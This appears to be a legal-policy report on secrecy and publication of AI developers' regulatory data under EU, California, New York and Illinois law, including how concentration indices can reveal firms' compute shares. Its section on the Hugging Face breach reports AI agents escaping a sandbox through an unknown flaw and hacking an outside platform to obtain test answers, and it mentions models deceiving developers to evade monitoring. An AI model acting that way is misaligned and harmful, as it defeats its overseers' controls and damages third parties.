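The secrecy of data about individual sites has caused a dispute. Schmidt and Joyner (2026), in *How Big Tech wrote secrecy into EU law*, reported that the Commission's first draft in December 2023 provided for the publication of aggregated data but contained no confidentiality clause. Microsoft and the lobby group DigitalEurope then proposed one, which appears almost word for word in the final text. Microsoft argued in its submission, quoted by Landmark Chambers, that figures on electricity use and data traffic would show competitors where demand was strongest and help attackers choose targets.

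Ten legal scholars told Schmidt and Joyner that the clause could breach EU transparency rules, especially under the Aarhus Convention, a treaty on access to environmental information. Landmark Chambers set out the strongest legal objection. In a 2010 case about pesticides, C-266/09, the Court of Justice held that authorities must weigh the interests for and against disclosing environmental information in each case. The committee that oversees the convention also found against Slovakia for declaring whole categories of nuclear information secret. A rule that makes every site's data confidential in advance looks hard to reconcile with either decision.

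An EU official said that the Commission had analysed the feedback it received and adopted a text reflecting it. According to sources close to the Commission, it fears that operators would stop reporting if it published data on individual sites. Compliance might be worse without the confidentiality clause, but the clause has not been enough to secure good compliance. Only about 36 percent of eligible data centres had reported by April 2026, and the Commission considered only 80 percent of the reported data accurate and reliable.

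In May 2026, members of the European Parliament called on the Commission to scrap the clause (Pollet, 2026, *EU lawmakers push to scrap Microsoft-backed energy secrecy rule for data centers*). The newsroom Lighthouse Reports filed a complaint under the convention in September (Stanciuc, 2026, *Complaint accuses EU of hiding data centres’ energy and water use*). Meanwhile, the Commission has proposed a common rating scheme for data centres (Wright, 2026, *European commission encourages more transparency for data centres*). It plans to publish scores for individual sites on a few indicators.

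The critics want data on individual sites as well as totals. Their legal argument could also apply to the training energy figures in AI developers' filings. The energy used to train a model is arguably environmental information, so an applicant might have a better chance of obtaining it than the compute figure. But the two figures are closely related, so releasing a model's energy use could let a rival estimate its compute.

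### Could the AI Office publish a concentration figure?

Suppose the AI Office has obtained technical documentation from five providers to check their compliance, and wants to publish the HHI of their training compute.

The argument for publishing the HHI is that Article 78 protects information that authorities obtain, and no company supplied the HHI. Publication also does not breach professional secrecy under the *Bank Austria* test if nobody can work out a company's compute from the HHI. The Court of Justice took a similarly limited view of secrecy in *Baumeister* (2018), holding that information in a financial supervisor's file is not automatically confidential.

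Opponents can point out that EU lawmakers have included clauses on publishing aggregate information in the data-centre rules, banking law and the EU Merger Regulation. The Parliament and Council left such a clause out of Article 78 in 2024 and did not add one in 2026, which might suggest that they did not want the AI Office to publish statistics.

The Merger Regulation provides that its secrecy rules "shall not prevent" the publication of surveys that contain no information on particular companies. That wording seems to clarify what secrecy covers more than it creates an exception. If so, the same limit could apply to Article 78 of the AI Act, even though Article 78 does not state it.

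The rules on necessity and deletion are a more serious obstacle. The AI Office may request only strictly necessary data, and a concentration figure is hard to justify as necessary for assessing risk or enforcing the Act, so the Office probably could not ask every provider for revenue or user numbers just to calculate market shares. Training compute is different, because the Office needs it anyway to check documentation and decide which models pose systemic risk. Article 78 limits what the Office may request but does not expressly ban further calculations from data it lawfully holds.

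Article 53(5) of the Act empowers the Commission to set methods for measuring and calculating compute figures, so that documentation is "comparable and verifiable". If the Commission used that power, differences in method would no longer distort an HHI based on compute.

Deletion need not prevent publication either, because the AI Office could calculate the HHI while it still needed the documentation for enforcement, then keep only the result. It may need the documentation for years, since the Commission can impose a fine up to five years after an infringement, or later if it interrupts the limitation period, for example by requesting information. But after deleting the data, the Office could not correct an old figure or check whether a new one, combined with the old, would reveal a company's compute.

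The Digital Omnibus added a rule that the AI Office may use information collected under its new powers over AI systems only for the purpose of the Act. No equally explicit rule covers models, although EU institutions may act only within the powers that the law gives them. Supporters of publication could argue that the Act aims to improve the functioning of the internal market, which concentration affects, but that reading is broad enough to justify almost any economic statistic. A narrower justification is that the Commission has to keep the compute threshold up to date. An aggregate figure in a public review of the threshold would serve that task directly, while a yearly bulletin on market concentration would have a less secure basis.

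The law probably allows the AI Office to publish a statistic based on compute data it already holds for enforcement, but not to collect new data for statistics. Even on a permissive reading, the Office must ensure that nobody can derive a company's figure from the result, which will be difficult with only five well-known providers.

The Commission could reduce the legal doubt by asking the companies for consent, since the confidentiality of business information mainly protects them. One refusal could leave the figure incomplete, however. The Commission could also collect the data under competition law instead of using the AI Office's files. Under Regulation 1/2003, it can open an inquiry into a whole sector if circumstances suggest that competition may be restricted or distorted. It can then require companies to supply the information it needs, including revenue and user numbers, and publish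 a report on the results.

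## Confidentiality of reports held by California's Office of Emergency Services

Section 22757.13 of California's Business and Professions Code, part of SB 53, keeps AI developers' reports to Cal OES secret but requires the agency to publish a summary of some of them every year without identifying any company. Article 78 has no such requirement. The summaries cover only critical safety incidents, so Cal OES, unlike the AI Office, has no data from which to calculate market shares.

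### How the law keeps the reports secret

The section sets up one channel for incident reports and another for internal-use summaries, in which large frontier developers assess the catastrophic risk from using their own models. The summaries get stricter protection. Under the text that Counsel Stack reproduces, Cal OES must take "all necessary precautions" to keep them from anyone without a specific need to know. This rule applies to "any reports related to internal use", so it may also cover an incident report if the developer says the incident involved internal use. The section has no such rule for other incident reports.

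The California Public Records Act, the state's freedom-of-information law, does not give the public access to three kinds of report:

1. reports of critical safety incidents;
2. summaries of internal-use assessments;
3. reports from "covered employees", who work on the risk of critical safety incidents and may report dangers or violations at their company.

This exemption is broader than the EU's exceptions to public access. The European Commission must release any part of a document that is not sensitive, while Cal OES can withhold an entire incident report. The exemption also has no end date, so Cal OES could still withhold a report years after the developer had withdrawn the model. However, Public Records Act exemptions generally allow an agency to withhold records but do not require it to. Cal OES could probably publish an old incident report, unless trade secret law or the need-to-know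 rule prevented it.

It is less clear whether the exemption covers documents that Cal OES staff write themselves, such as a spreadsheet of incidents by month, because the text mentions only the reports. If someone requested the spreadsheet, Cal OES could still invoke the Public Records Act's general balancing test, which lets an agency withhold a record when the public interest in secrecy clearly outweighs the public interest in disclosure.

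Cal OES and the state's Attorney General may also send incident reports and employee reports to the Legislature, the Governor, the federal government and appropriate state agencies. They must first "strongly consider" any risks related to trade secrets, public safety, the developer's cybersecurity or national security. They only have to consider these risks, so they could still send a report that contains trade secrets.

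SB 53's exemption mentions only the California Public Records Act, so a report's confidentiality may depend on other laws once it leaves Cal OES. The California Legislature has its own open-records law, and federal agencies are subject to the federal Freedom of Information Act. Both laws have exemptions, including a federal one for confidential commercial information, but these are not identical to SB 53's.

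The list of reports that officials may pass on does not include internal-use summaries. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, find such restrictions in state laws confusing. They argue that assessments of internal use are perhaps the most likely source of information relevant to national security, which is mainly a federal responsibility.

A developer that discovers an imminent risk of death or serious injury must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. That authority need not be Cal OES, so the agency may not learn of the incident until the developer files its ordinary report, which is due within 15 days of discovery.

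### The yearly report

The first yearly report of "anonymized and aggregated information" on incidents is due on 1 January 2027. The section requires Cal OES to send the report to the Legislature and the Governor but does not separately require the agency to publish it. The public will probably be able to read it, because California's register of agency reports has a column for links and Cal OES lists past reports on its website under *Reports to the Legislature*. In August 2026, neither had an AI incident report.

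The clause does not cover internal-use summaries or any measure of the market. SB 53 separately requires the California Department of Technology to review the law's definitions, including the compute threshold, every year. That review would be a natural place for a statistic on training compute if the state collected compute figures.

Even for incidents, the published count may differ from the number of reports developers file. The section sets no deadline for reviewing a report, so an incident from December may appear a year late. If Cal OES decides after review that an event was not a critical safety incident, the event probably does not belong in the count. The section does not require the agency to say how many reports of such events it received.

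Cal OES must anonymize and aggregate the information in its report. Separately, it must leave out anything that would compromise a developer's trade secrets or cybersecurity, public safety or national security, and anything another law prohibits it from disclosing. A statement that one developer had lost control of a model and that someone was injured, for example, contains no trade secret and may not help an attacker, so it could meet the second requirement. But if readers could tell which developer it was, the statement would not be anonymized in any useful sense.

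SB 53 does not define "anonymized" or "aggregated". It sets no method and no minimum count. Statistical offices commonly use such a minimum, and Cal OES could adopt its own. But the report is due every January, so the agency could not wait for enough incidents to accumulate. In a year with few incidents, it would have to publish a vague statement such as "fewer than three incidents", which might be all the information in the report.

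### The Hugging Face breach

On 16 July 2026, Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets, announced that an autonomous AI agent had broken into its systems. Five days later, OpenAI said its own models were responsible. According to Arnold and Llerena, OpenAI was testing how well agents built on GPT-5.6 Sol and a powerful unreleased model could carry out cyberattacks. It had turned off the safety classifiers that block such activity in its products and confined the models to a sandbox, a computing environment without internet access. The agents used a previously unknown software flaw to escape, then broke into Hugging Face to get the answers to the test.

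California officials said that the breach did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold, as Pho (2026), in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*, reported. Arnold and Llerena had explained in July why it might not. Three of the law's four categories of critical safety incident require actual harm:

- death or injury that results from unauthorized access to a model's weights;
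- death or injury that results from loss of control of a model;
- harm from a catastrophic risk, which means more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident.

The fourth category covers a model that deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring. The deception must happen outside an evaluation designed to elicit it, and in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Arnold and Llerena thought the agents had arguably deceived OpenAI, though nobody outside the company knew whether the agents had tried to hide their actions. The test was meant to measure hacking skills, not to provoke an attack on a real company. The condition about catastrophic risk seemed the hardest to meet, since the breach injured nobody and did limited financial damage.

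OpenAI did notify the EU authorities, according to GovAI's September 2026 policy brief *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*. The same breach could therefore appear in an EU count of serious incidents but not in California's.

#### If the count is zero

If no developer has reported a qualifying incident by the first yearly report, Cal OES would correctly publish a count of zero. Readers could easily conclude that 2026 had been a safe year, even though the Governor of California's November announcement refers to dozens of recent incidents in which models escaped testing environments and exploited vulnerabilities on outside platforms. To avoid misleading people, Cal OES would have to explain next to the figure how much harm an incident must cause before it counts.

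A total of zero also reveals every developer's exact figure, because each must have had none. This will rarely hurt a company commercially. It could be awkward for one that has had a serious incident if outsiders think the incident met the threshold, because they can tell that either the company did not report it or Cal OES did not count it.

#### If the count is one

Suppose officials had counted the Hugging Face breach as a qualifying incident, and it was the only one that year. A report of "one incident, associated with internal use" would not name OpenAI, but anyone who had followed the news would recognize the company. That alone would do little harm, since OpenAI had announced its role.

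Publishing any further detail could reveal confidential information. Arnold and Llerena list facts about the breach that outsiders did not know in July, including how OpenAI detected it, how long detection took and how well the sandbox was built. If Cal OES published an average time to detection based on only one incident, the average would be OpenAI's own figure, and readers could identify the company from press coverage.

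A count of one can also point to the wrong company. If another developer had privately reported a different incident, many readers would assume that OpenAI had filed the report. OpenAI and every other developer that had not filed would have good reason to say so. If there were only five developers and four truthfully denied filing, readers could identify the fifth. SB 53 does not prohibit such denials, and Cal OES could hardly correct a false one without breaking its promise of anonymity.

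The developer that filed the report learns the most, because it can subtract its own incidents from the total. The table assumes five developers and no reports from the public.

| Published count | What everyone learns | What a developer that had one incident learns |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | No developer had an incident | Cal OES did not count its incident |
| 1 | One developer had one incident and four had none | None of its four rivals had an incident |
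| 2 | Either one developer had two incidents or two had one each | Exactly one rival had an incident |

The number of companies is small enough for these inferences to matter. In October 2025, the Carnegie Endowment (2025) wrote that outside analysts estimated only a few models were above California's compute threshold, including recent ones from OpenAI and xAI. It expected other major developers to cross the threshold soon. A few more companies would make these inferences harder, except when only one company is in the news.

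### The proposals of November 2026

After the breach, several parties, including OpenAI, pressed for the law to be widened. OpenAI had opposed SB 53, but in August it asked the state to strengthen the law (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). The company wanted it to "be amended to expand safeguards" (quoted in Chen, 2026, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*). The state's Attorney General also subpoenaed OpenAI over a series of incidents (CBS News, 2026, *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*). The state can therefore investigate incidents that developers had no duty to report, and the Cal OES report does not have to include what the state learns from those investigations.

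On 18 November the state's Government Operations Agency, which had consulted Cal OES and a group of outside experts, released *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*. The Governor's announcement lists wider incident reporting, independent testing, power for the state to order an emergency shutdown, and more transparency about the use of AI to develop new AI. It lists no change to the secrecy of incident reports, no minimum count for the yearly report and no measure of concentration.

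Wider reporting could still make the yearly report more useful. If developers had to report near misses and escapes from test environments, the count would probably rise from zero or one to a number large enough to show a trend. A total of 40 would also reveal less about each company than a total of one, as long as no single developer accounted for most of the incidents.

The proposals are not yet law. Governor Newsom leaves office in January, and his elected successor, Xavier Becerra, has promised to move quickly on legislation, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026). AVERI, a nonprofit that works on outside audits of AI developers, urged Newsom to call a special session or use his existing powers instead of waiting. Either way, the first yearly report will almost certainly use the current definition of an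 incident.

The Carnegie Endowment published *Trust but Verify*, a guide to carrying out SB 53, eight days before the state's report. In its summary, Singer and colleagues say that California must decide how to triage information about incidents and must ensure that the government receives enough information about serious ones. They describe SB 53 as a way to produce evidence for future policy while government bodies verify what companies tell them. The summary therefore gives priority to getting information to officials, and it does not propose a rule for publishing incident counts. Michael Chen, one of the guide's writers, has since joined Cal OES, so at least one person at the agency has worked on these choices.

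### New York and Illinois

The New York and Illinois laws define a critical safety incident exactly as California's does, so a count in either state could be just as low.

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will make the detailed rules, according to a law firm's alert, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Reports must include the same four items as in California, and large frontier developers must also submit summaries of their internal-use assessments, under the text in the New York State Senate's *Reporting* (2026). The main difference for publication is the department's power to make rules. It may consider "additional reporting or publication requirements" that would help safety and transparency, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety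 Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. New York could perhaps use this power to set a minimum count or require compute figures without a new law. A rule about market concentration would be harder to justify, since the stated purpose is safety and transparency.

New York also collects ownership statements, which SB 53 does not require. The New York State Senate's *Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026) requires a privately held developer to list everyone who owns at least 5 percent of it or did so in the previous five years. If the developer or its ultimate parent is publicly traded, the list covers only owners of at least 50 percent, so it may well be empty. Developers renew the statement every two years, or sooner if ownership or other important information changes.

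These statements could show that one investor owns part of two competing developers, which market shares would not reveal. They could not be used to calculate how much of the industry that investor controls, because the law requires the owners' names but not the exact size of their stakes.

The office must publish a list of the large frontier developers that have filed, but must leave out their contact details. Since the law excludes only those details, the office could arguably publish the owners' names as well, though the section doesn't require it. Even a bare list would be useful, because the number of companies determines the lowest possible HHI. It would also help anyone trying to guess which developer was behind an "anonymized" incident.

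Large frontier developers in New York could also learn about their competitors from their bills for the cost of administering the law. They pay this cost in "pro rata shares", but the section does not specify the basis for dividing it. If the department used revenue, the second-largest company in the invented Market A would pay 25 percent of the total. If that company's revenue were $5 billion, it could work out that the five companies together had revenue of $20 billion. If the department split the cost equally, the bill would reveal only how many companies were paying.

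The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* has nearly the same ownership statement, published list and pro rata fee, also from 1 January 2027, though developers renew the statement every year. Other duties start later, and Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) gives 1 January 2028 as the date from which safety frameworks are due. It describes the core requirements as substantially the same as those of California and New York. The Act's secrecy and publication terms differ from California's in several ways.

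| | California | Illinois |
|---|---|---|
| Exempt from public records requests | Incident reports, internal-use summaries, employee reports | The same three, plus unredacted audit reports and auditors' working papers |
| Reports that officials may pass on | Incident reports and employee reports | Incident reports |
| First yearly report | From 1 January 2027 | By 1 January 2029 |
| Contents of the yearly report | Anonymized and aggregated information on reviewed incidents | The same, plus recommended changes to the law, relevant developments and other information the agency considers relevant to model safety |
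| Minimum count | None | None |

The extra contents of the Illinois report would let officials include an aggregate statistic drawn from the internal-use summaries, such as the number of developers that had assessed a particular risk, if they considered it relevant to the safety of frontier models. The same exclusions for trade secrets and security would apply.

### The arguments over secrecy

Defenders of secrecy mainly argue that companies report more candidly in private. The definition of an incident is vague enough that a developer will often be unsure whether it has to file. Filing in a doubtful case carries little risk if the report stays confidential, but if it may become public, the company's lawyers have a reason to read the definition narrowly and keep the description short. Arnold and Llerena add that, while reporting is mostly voluntary, companies that offer information face more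 scrutiny than those that keep quiet. They want clear rules on confidentiality, and suggest that laws could let companies anonymize and aggregate some of their reports before submitting them. That would make candid reporting less risky for companies, but it would also make it harder for the government to tell whether one company was having most of the problems.

Critics can reply that confidentiality has not been enough to make companies report. EU law also protects incident reports from disclosure, yet OpenAI did not report a May 2026 incident involving RubyGems, according to LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*. OpenAI has not said whether it told the AI Office about a breach of an Australian government health portal the following month. LawAI attributes the gap in reporting at least partly to uncertainty about what the law covers, which confidentiality does not resolve.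 These cases suggest that a clearer duty would help more than stricter secrecy, though they don't show that publicity would be harmless, since companies might have reported even less without confidentiality. GovAI recommends testing another incentive, a safe harbor that gives companies some legal protection if they report early and candidly.

The security argument is easier to support with an example such as the Hugging Face breach. A full account of the breach would have included a previously unknown software flaw, and publishing it before a fix was ready would have helped other attackers. That is a good reason to delay publication, but a weaker reason for a permanent exemption. Defenders of the exemption can answer that some details stay dangerous for much longer, such as how a developer monitors its models and what the monitoring misses. A law could address both concerns by requiring the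 release of older reports with those details removed, but SB 53 does not require this.

The main objection to secrecy is that nobody outside government can check Cal OES's work. With only an anonymized total, readers cannot tell whether Cal OES applied the threshold consistently or missed a report. Outsiders could question the decision on the Hugging Face breach only because both companies had described it publicly. If a model had caused similar trouble entirely inside one developer's systems, there would have been no outside victim to announce it. GovAI notes that the public learned of recent incidents from researchers, AI companies, the companies that were attacked and government evaluators, even though several jurisdictions already had reporting rules.

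Some outside checking is possible, because the Attorney General and the Legislature can see incident reports and elected officials can question Cal OES about them in private. But Cal OES and the Attorney General have no duty to pass the reports on, and legislators cannot easily ask about a report they don't know exists. The law does not provide for passing on internal-use summaries at all.

Secrecy also limits what other developers can learn. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) lists preventing repeated harms as one use of incident reports, and a yearly total does not help with that. The industry prefers to send details to those who can act on them, and the Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) calls for timely notice of "actionable information to the right sets of actors".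 Arnold and Llerena agree that capable officials should get more detail, but they also want some public discussion. After the Hugging Face breach, academics, sceptics and employees of rival companies asked many of the most useful questions, and most of the relevant experts work outside government.

Independent auditors could provide some outside scrutiny while the reports stay confidential. Illinois will require large frontier developers to hire an auditor every year and to publish the audit report with redactions. But the audit covers the section of the law on safety frameworks, and the duty to report incidents is in a different section. An auditor would have to check that a developer follows its own procedures for identifying and responding to incidents, but not necessarily that it reported each incident to the state.

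## How a published concentration figure can reveal one company's number

An HHI of training compute is the sum of the companies' squared shares. It does not include any individual company's figure, but a reader who knows some of the shares can work backwards to the others. The invented Markets A and B show how close such a reader can get when the regulator publishes exact figures.

### What an outsider learns from the HHI

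Suppose an outsider knows only the HHI. The algebra is simplest if shares are written as fractions that add up to 1, which turns Market A's HHI of 2,750 into 0.275.

The upper limit on the largest share, *s*₁, follows from the definition. The HHI is *s*₁² plus the squares of the other shares, and squares are never negative, so:

*s*₁² ≤ HHI, and therefore *s*₁ ≤ √HHI

For the lower limit, note that no share is larger than *s*₁. Each company's squared share is therefore at most *s*₁ times its share. Adding up over all companies gives:

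HHI ≤ *s*₁ × (*s*₁ + *s*₂ + … + *s*ₙ) = *s*₁ × 1 = *s*₁

The largest share therefore lies between the HHI and its square root. In Market A, the range is 27.5 to 52.4 percent, and the true share is 40 percent. In Market B, the range is 54.1 to 73.6 percent, and the true share is 70 percent.

An outsider who also knows that there are five companies can do better. For a given leader, the HHI is lowest when the other four companies are equal. In Market A, this means:

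*s*₁² + (1 − *s*₁)²/4 ≤ 0.275
5*s*₁² − 2*s*₁ − 0.1 ≤ 0
*s*₁ ≤ 0.445

The HHI is highest when as many companies as possible are as large as the leader and one more has whatever is left. In Market A, that means three companies with *s*₁ each and a fourth with the rest:

3*s*₁² + (1 − 3*s*₁)² ≥ 0.275
12*s*₁² − 6*s*₁ + 0.725 ≥ 0
*s*₁ ≥ 0.296

The range is now 29.6 to 44.5 percent. The same reasoning gives 64.4 to 72.3 percent in Market B, where the leader has more than half the market and, at the extreme, one other company could hold all the rest.

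A company's count is easier to work out from an HHI than its compute, because counts are whole numbers. If a regulator reported three incidents and an HHI of 5,556, one company must have had two incidents and another company one. Three incidents at one company would give 10,000, and one at each of three companies would give 3,333.

### What a rival learns

The second company in Market A knows its own share is 25 percent, so it can subtract 25 from 100 and 25² from the HHI. The other four companies' shares must add up to 75, and their squares to 2,750 − 625 = 2,125.

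Call the largest of those four shares *x*. The other three add up to 75 − *x*, and their squares add up to 2,125 − *x*². The sum of three squares is smallest when the three shares are equal, so:

(75 − *x*)²/3 ≤ 2,125 − *x*²
4*x*² − 150*x* − 750 ≤ 0
*x* ≤ 42.0

The sum of squares is largest when a second company also has *x* and a third has the remainder, 75 − 2*x*:

2*x*² + (75 − 2*x*)² ≥ 2,125
6*x*² − 300*x* + 3,500 ≥ 0
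*x* ≥ 31.5

The second company can therefore calculate that the leader's share is between about 31.5 and 42.0 percent. This range assumes the second company does not know its own rank, since at the bottom of the range two companies are larger than it is. If it knows it is second, only the leader can have more than 25 percent, and the lower limit rises to 36.2 percent.

In Market B, the second company can work out the leader's share almost exactly. It has 22 percent, so the other four shares add up to 78 and their squares to 4,930. The same two steps place the leader between 69.7 and 70.1 percent. The range is narrow because the leader's square makes up nearly all of the 4,930, so the split among the three small companies barely affects the result.

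#### Three companies

With only three companies, the HHI and a company's own share are always enough. Call that company's share *a* and its rivals' shares *x* and *y*. Then:

*x* + *y* = 100 − *a* = *S*
*x*² + *y*² = HHI − *a*² = *Q*

Squaring the first equation gives *x*² + 2*xy* + *y*² = *S*², so 2*xy* = *S*² − *Q*. The square of the difference between the rivals is then:

(*x* − *y*)² = *Q* − 2*xy* = 2*Q* − *S*²

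With the sum and the difference, the company has both shares:

*x*, *y* = (*S* ± √(2*Q* − *S*²))/2

Suppose three companies have shares of 50, 30 and 20 percent, which gives an HHI of 3,800. For the company with 30 percent, *S* is 70 and *Q* is 2,900. The square root is 30, so the rivals have 50 and 20 percent. The formula does not show which rival has which share, but with only three companies that is usually easy to guess.

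Guidance for statistical staff can miss the risk that a company will use its own share to work out its rivals' shares. *The SACRO guide to statistical output checking* (Ritchie 2023) advises people who check researchers' results before release. It rates an HHI as safe if it covers more than two companies and is below a threshold such as 0.81. Above that threshold, the square root of the HHI is close to the largest share. One of the guide's examples shows that shares of 45, 45 and 10 percent give an HHI of about 0.42, as do shares of 58, 22 and 20 percent. An outsider cannot tell these two markets apart from the HHI, but a company that knows it has 20 percent can calculate, even from the rounded figure, that its rivals have about 57 and 23 percent.

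Market B also passes the test, with an HHI of 0.54. The threshold protects the leader reasonably well from an outsider who takes the square root of the HHI, but not from the second-largest company. The guide covers research on all kinds of data, where an intruder rarely knows a respondent's exact share, but in a market of five AI developers every company knows its own figure.

### Publishing several measures together

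In Market A, anyone who sees a CR3 of 85 and a CR4 of 95 can calculate the two smallest companies' shares. The fourth company has 95 − 85 = 10 percent and the fifth has 100 − 95 = 5 percent. Concentration ratios alone reveal little about the leader, whose share in this case could be anywhere from 28.3 to 65 percent.

Griffiths and colleagues suggest reducing the risk by publishing a ratio that covers more companies, such as the top ten instead of the top three. That makes sense in an industry of hundreds of companies, but in a market of five, replacing CR3 with CR4 reveals the smallest company's exact share.

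The ratios become more revealing when a rival combines them with the HHI. From CR4, the second company in Market A knows that the fifth has 5 percent. The three remaining shares then add up to 70 and their squares to 2,750 − 625 − 25 = 2,100. Repeating the earlier steps with two other companies instead of three gives:

(70 − *x*)²/2 ≤ 2,100 − *x*², so *x* ≤ 41.0
2*x*² + (70 − 2*x*)² ≥ 2,100, so *x* ≥ 32.2

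If the regulator also publishes CR3, the second company knows that the fourth has 10 percent. The two shares still unknown add up to 60 and their squares add up to 2,000, so their product is (3,600 − 2,000)/2 = 800. The only two numbers with that sum and product are 40 and 20, so the second company knows every share in the market.

| Who is calculating | Published measures | Leader's share in Market A (%) | Leader's share in Market B (%) |
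|---|---|---|---|
| Outsider | HHI | 27.5–52.4 | 54.1–73.6 |
| Outsider who knows there are five companies | HHI | 29.6–44.5 | 64.4–72.3 |
| Outsider who knows there are five companies | HHI, CR3 and CR4 | 34.3–40.4 | 68.6–71.3 |
| Second company | HHI | 31.5–42.0 | 69.7–70.1 |
| Second company | HHI and CR4 | 32.2–41.0 | 69.9–70.0 |
| Second company | HHI, CR3 and CR4 | 40 | 70 |

If a regulator publishes the combined share of the top two companies and that of the top three, subtracting one from the other gives the third company's exact share, even if the two ratios move together closely across industries. *Does the Choice of Concentration Ratio Really Matter?* (Kwoka, 1979) used data on 314 US manufacturing industries to test a belief among economists that the choice of ratio matters little because the measures are so closely correlated. The share of the top two companies had a correlation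 of 0.991 with the share of the top three, but only 0.708 with the share of the third company alone.

### From shares to amounts

Once the market total is public, a reader can convert a share into an amount. If Market A's total is 5 × 10^26 operations, the leader's true figure is 2 × 10^26, and the second company's range of 31.5 to 42.0 percent corresponds to about 1.6 to 2.1 × 10^26 operations.

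A company knows how much compute it used, but it needs the total to work out its share. The rival's calculation therefore depends on a published total or a good estimate of one.

Suppose the regulator publishes the HHI but not the total. The second company used 1.25 × 10^26 operations and thinks the total is between 4 and 6 × 10^26, so its own share could be anywhere from 21 to 31 percent. Repeating the calculation across that range, it can conclude only that its largest rival used between about 1.1 and 2.6 × 10^26 operations, a range nearly three times as wide as when it knew the total.

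Ritchie similarly argues that publishing an HHI without a total carries limited risk. A regulator could publish the HHI and keep the total secret, but readers would not know how large the market is or how fast it is growing. The protection also weakens as outsiders' estimates of the total improve.

### Comparing one release with the next

Differencing means comparing two statistics that cover almost the same respondents to learn about the one included in only one of them. In Ritchie's example, average earnings in a village of 16 people are £49,125. A researcher leaves out the highest earner and publishes an average of £32,400 for the other 15. The two totals are £786,000 and £486,000, so the highest earner makes £300,000.

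A yearly release can have the same effect. Suppose the fourth company leaves Market A and the others' compute stays the same. The total falls from 5 × 10^26 to 4.5 × 10^26 operations, and everyone can see that the departed company had 5 × 10^25 operations.

Ritchie sees "no meaningful differencing risk" for the HHI, because adding a respondent changes the total and therefore every share. But all the shares change by the same factor, which a reader can reverse. If a company with share *s* leaves and the others keep their relative sizes, then, in fractions:

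new HHI = (old HHI − *s*²)/(1 − *s*)²

In Market A, the HHI rises from 0.2750 to 0.3272 when the fourth company leaves. Putting these numbers into the formula and rearranging gives:

1.3272*s*² − 0.6544*s* + 0.0522 = 0

The two solutions are 10.0 and 39.3 percent. Anyone who knows that the departed company was one of the smaller ones can pick the right solution without knowing any total. The calculation still works if the remaining companies all grow at the same rate.

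In practice, the remaining companies' compute will grow at different rates, which gives some protection. If the leader's compute had also risen by 10 percent that year, the new HHI would be 0.3379, and the formula would put the departed company's share at 12.3 percent instead of 10. AI developers' compute can change much faster than that, so comparing the HHIs from two years will often give a poor estimate.

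Cumulative figures lack that protection, because the compute used to train an existing model does not change. Suppose a regulator publishes the total for all models it has on file each year, and the total rises from 5 × 10^26 to 5.6 × 10^26 operations. If only one model was added that year, training it took 6 × 10^25 operations. Its public release date may well be enough to identify the model.

A company can also leave by merging with another. If their shares are *a* and *b*, the HHI counts (*a* + *b*)² instead of *a*² + *b*², so it rises by 2*ab*. Competition authorities use this change, which they call the delta, to screen mergers, according to a European draft notice on the U.S. Department of Justice's website. If the fourth and fifth companies in Market A merge, the HHI rises by 100, so the product of their shares is 50. A reader who learns from the press that their combined share is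 15 percent can work out that their individual shares were 10 and 5 percent.

### What readers already know

Any reliable outside figure can replace a company's own share in these calculations. If the second company in Market A publishes its share, any outsider can place the leader's share between 31.5 and 42.0 percent, the same range the second company can calculate. If the second company then learns from a press report that the third has 20 percent, it knows that the three remaining shares add up to 55 and their squares to 1,725. The leader's share must then be between 37.8 and 40.2 percent.

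Securities filings would help an outsider most when the HHI is based on revenue, because listed companies must publish their revenue. They help less if a large company does not report its AI revenue separately. For compute, the public estimates discussed earlier are often too rough to help. They put the share of Market A's leader between 18 and 67 percent, a wider range than an outsider gets from the HHI alone. Such estimates can still establish the companies' ranking, and knowing only the ranking narrowed the second company's range to between 36.2 and 42.0 percent.

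Researchers already use outside data on market shares. The US census did not publish the shares of the ten largest companies in each industry, so Kwoka took them from a private market research firm after checking that its estimates were reliable. Similar sources exist for AI. *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a paper on supply-chain chokepoints, calculates HHIs for AI supply markets from public data. Where a source does not report every participant separately, the paper uses assumptions that make each index a minimum.

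Economists have mostly worked on the reverse problem of estimating an unpublished HHI from published concentration ratios. Kwoka (1985) explains in *The Herfindahl Index in Theory and Practice* that the four-firm ratio long remained the usual measure in the United States because it was readily available from the census. Schmalensee (1977) built twelve substitute indexes from census data in *Using the H-index of concentration with published data* and compared them with the HHI.

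Naldi and Flamini (2014), in *The CR4 index and the interval estimation of the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index*, give exact limits on the HHI when the four largest market shares are known. The HHI must be at least the sum of the squares of those shares, and it is highest when the remaining companies are as large as they can be without overtaking the fourth. In their smartphone data, Samsung had 30.3 percent, Apple 19.1, Huawei 4.0 and LG 3.8. The other companies had 42.8 percent between them, and none could be larger than LG, so the HHI had to lie between 1,313 and 1,473.

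An intruder can use these limits to check its estimates. If its estimates of the four largest shares imply an HHI between 1,313 and 1,473 and the regulator publishes 1,600, at least one estimate is wrong, and the intruder can adjust the one it trusts least. A published HHI can therefore improve a rival's existing estimates even when it would reveal little to someone who had none.

### How much precision would harm a company

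Publishing an HHI would not necessarily disclose a trade secret, even if it lets a company narrow the range of a rival's possible shares. Every informative statistic about a small market does that for someone. Under the *Bank Austria* test, the question is whether disclosure is liable to cause serious harm, and a company that learns its rival has between 30 and 45 percent of the market may be unable to use that information.

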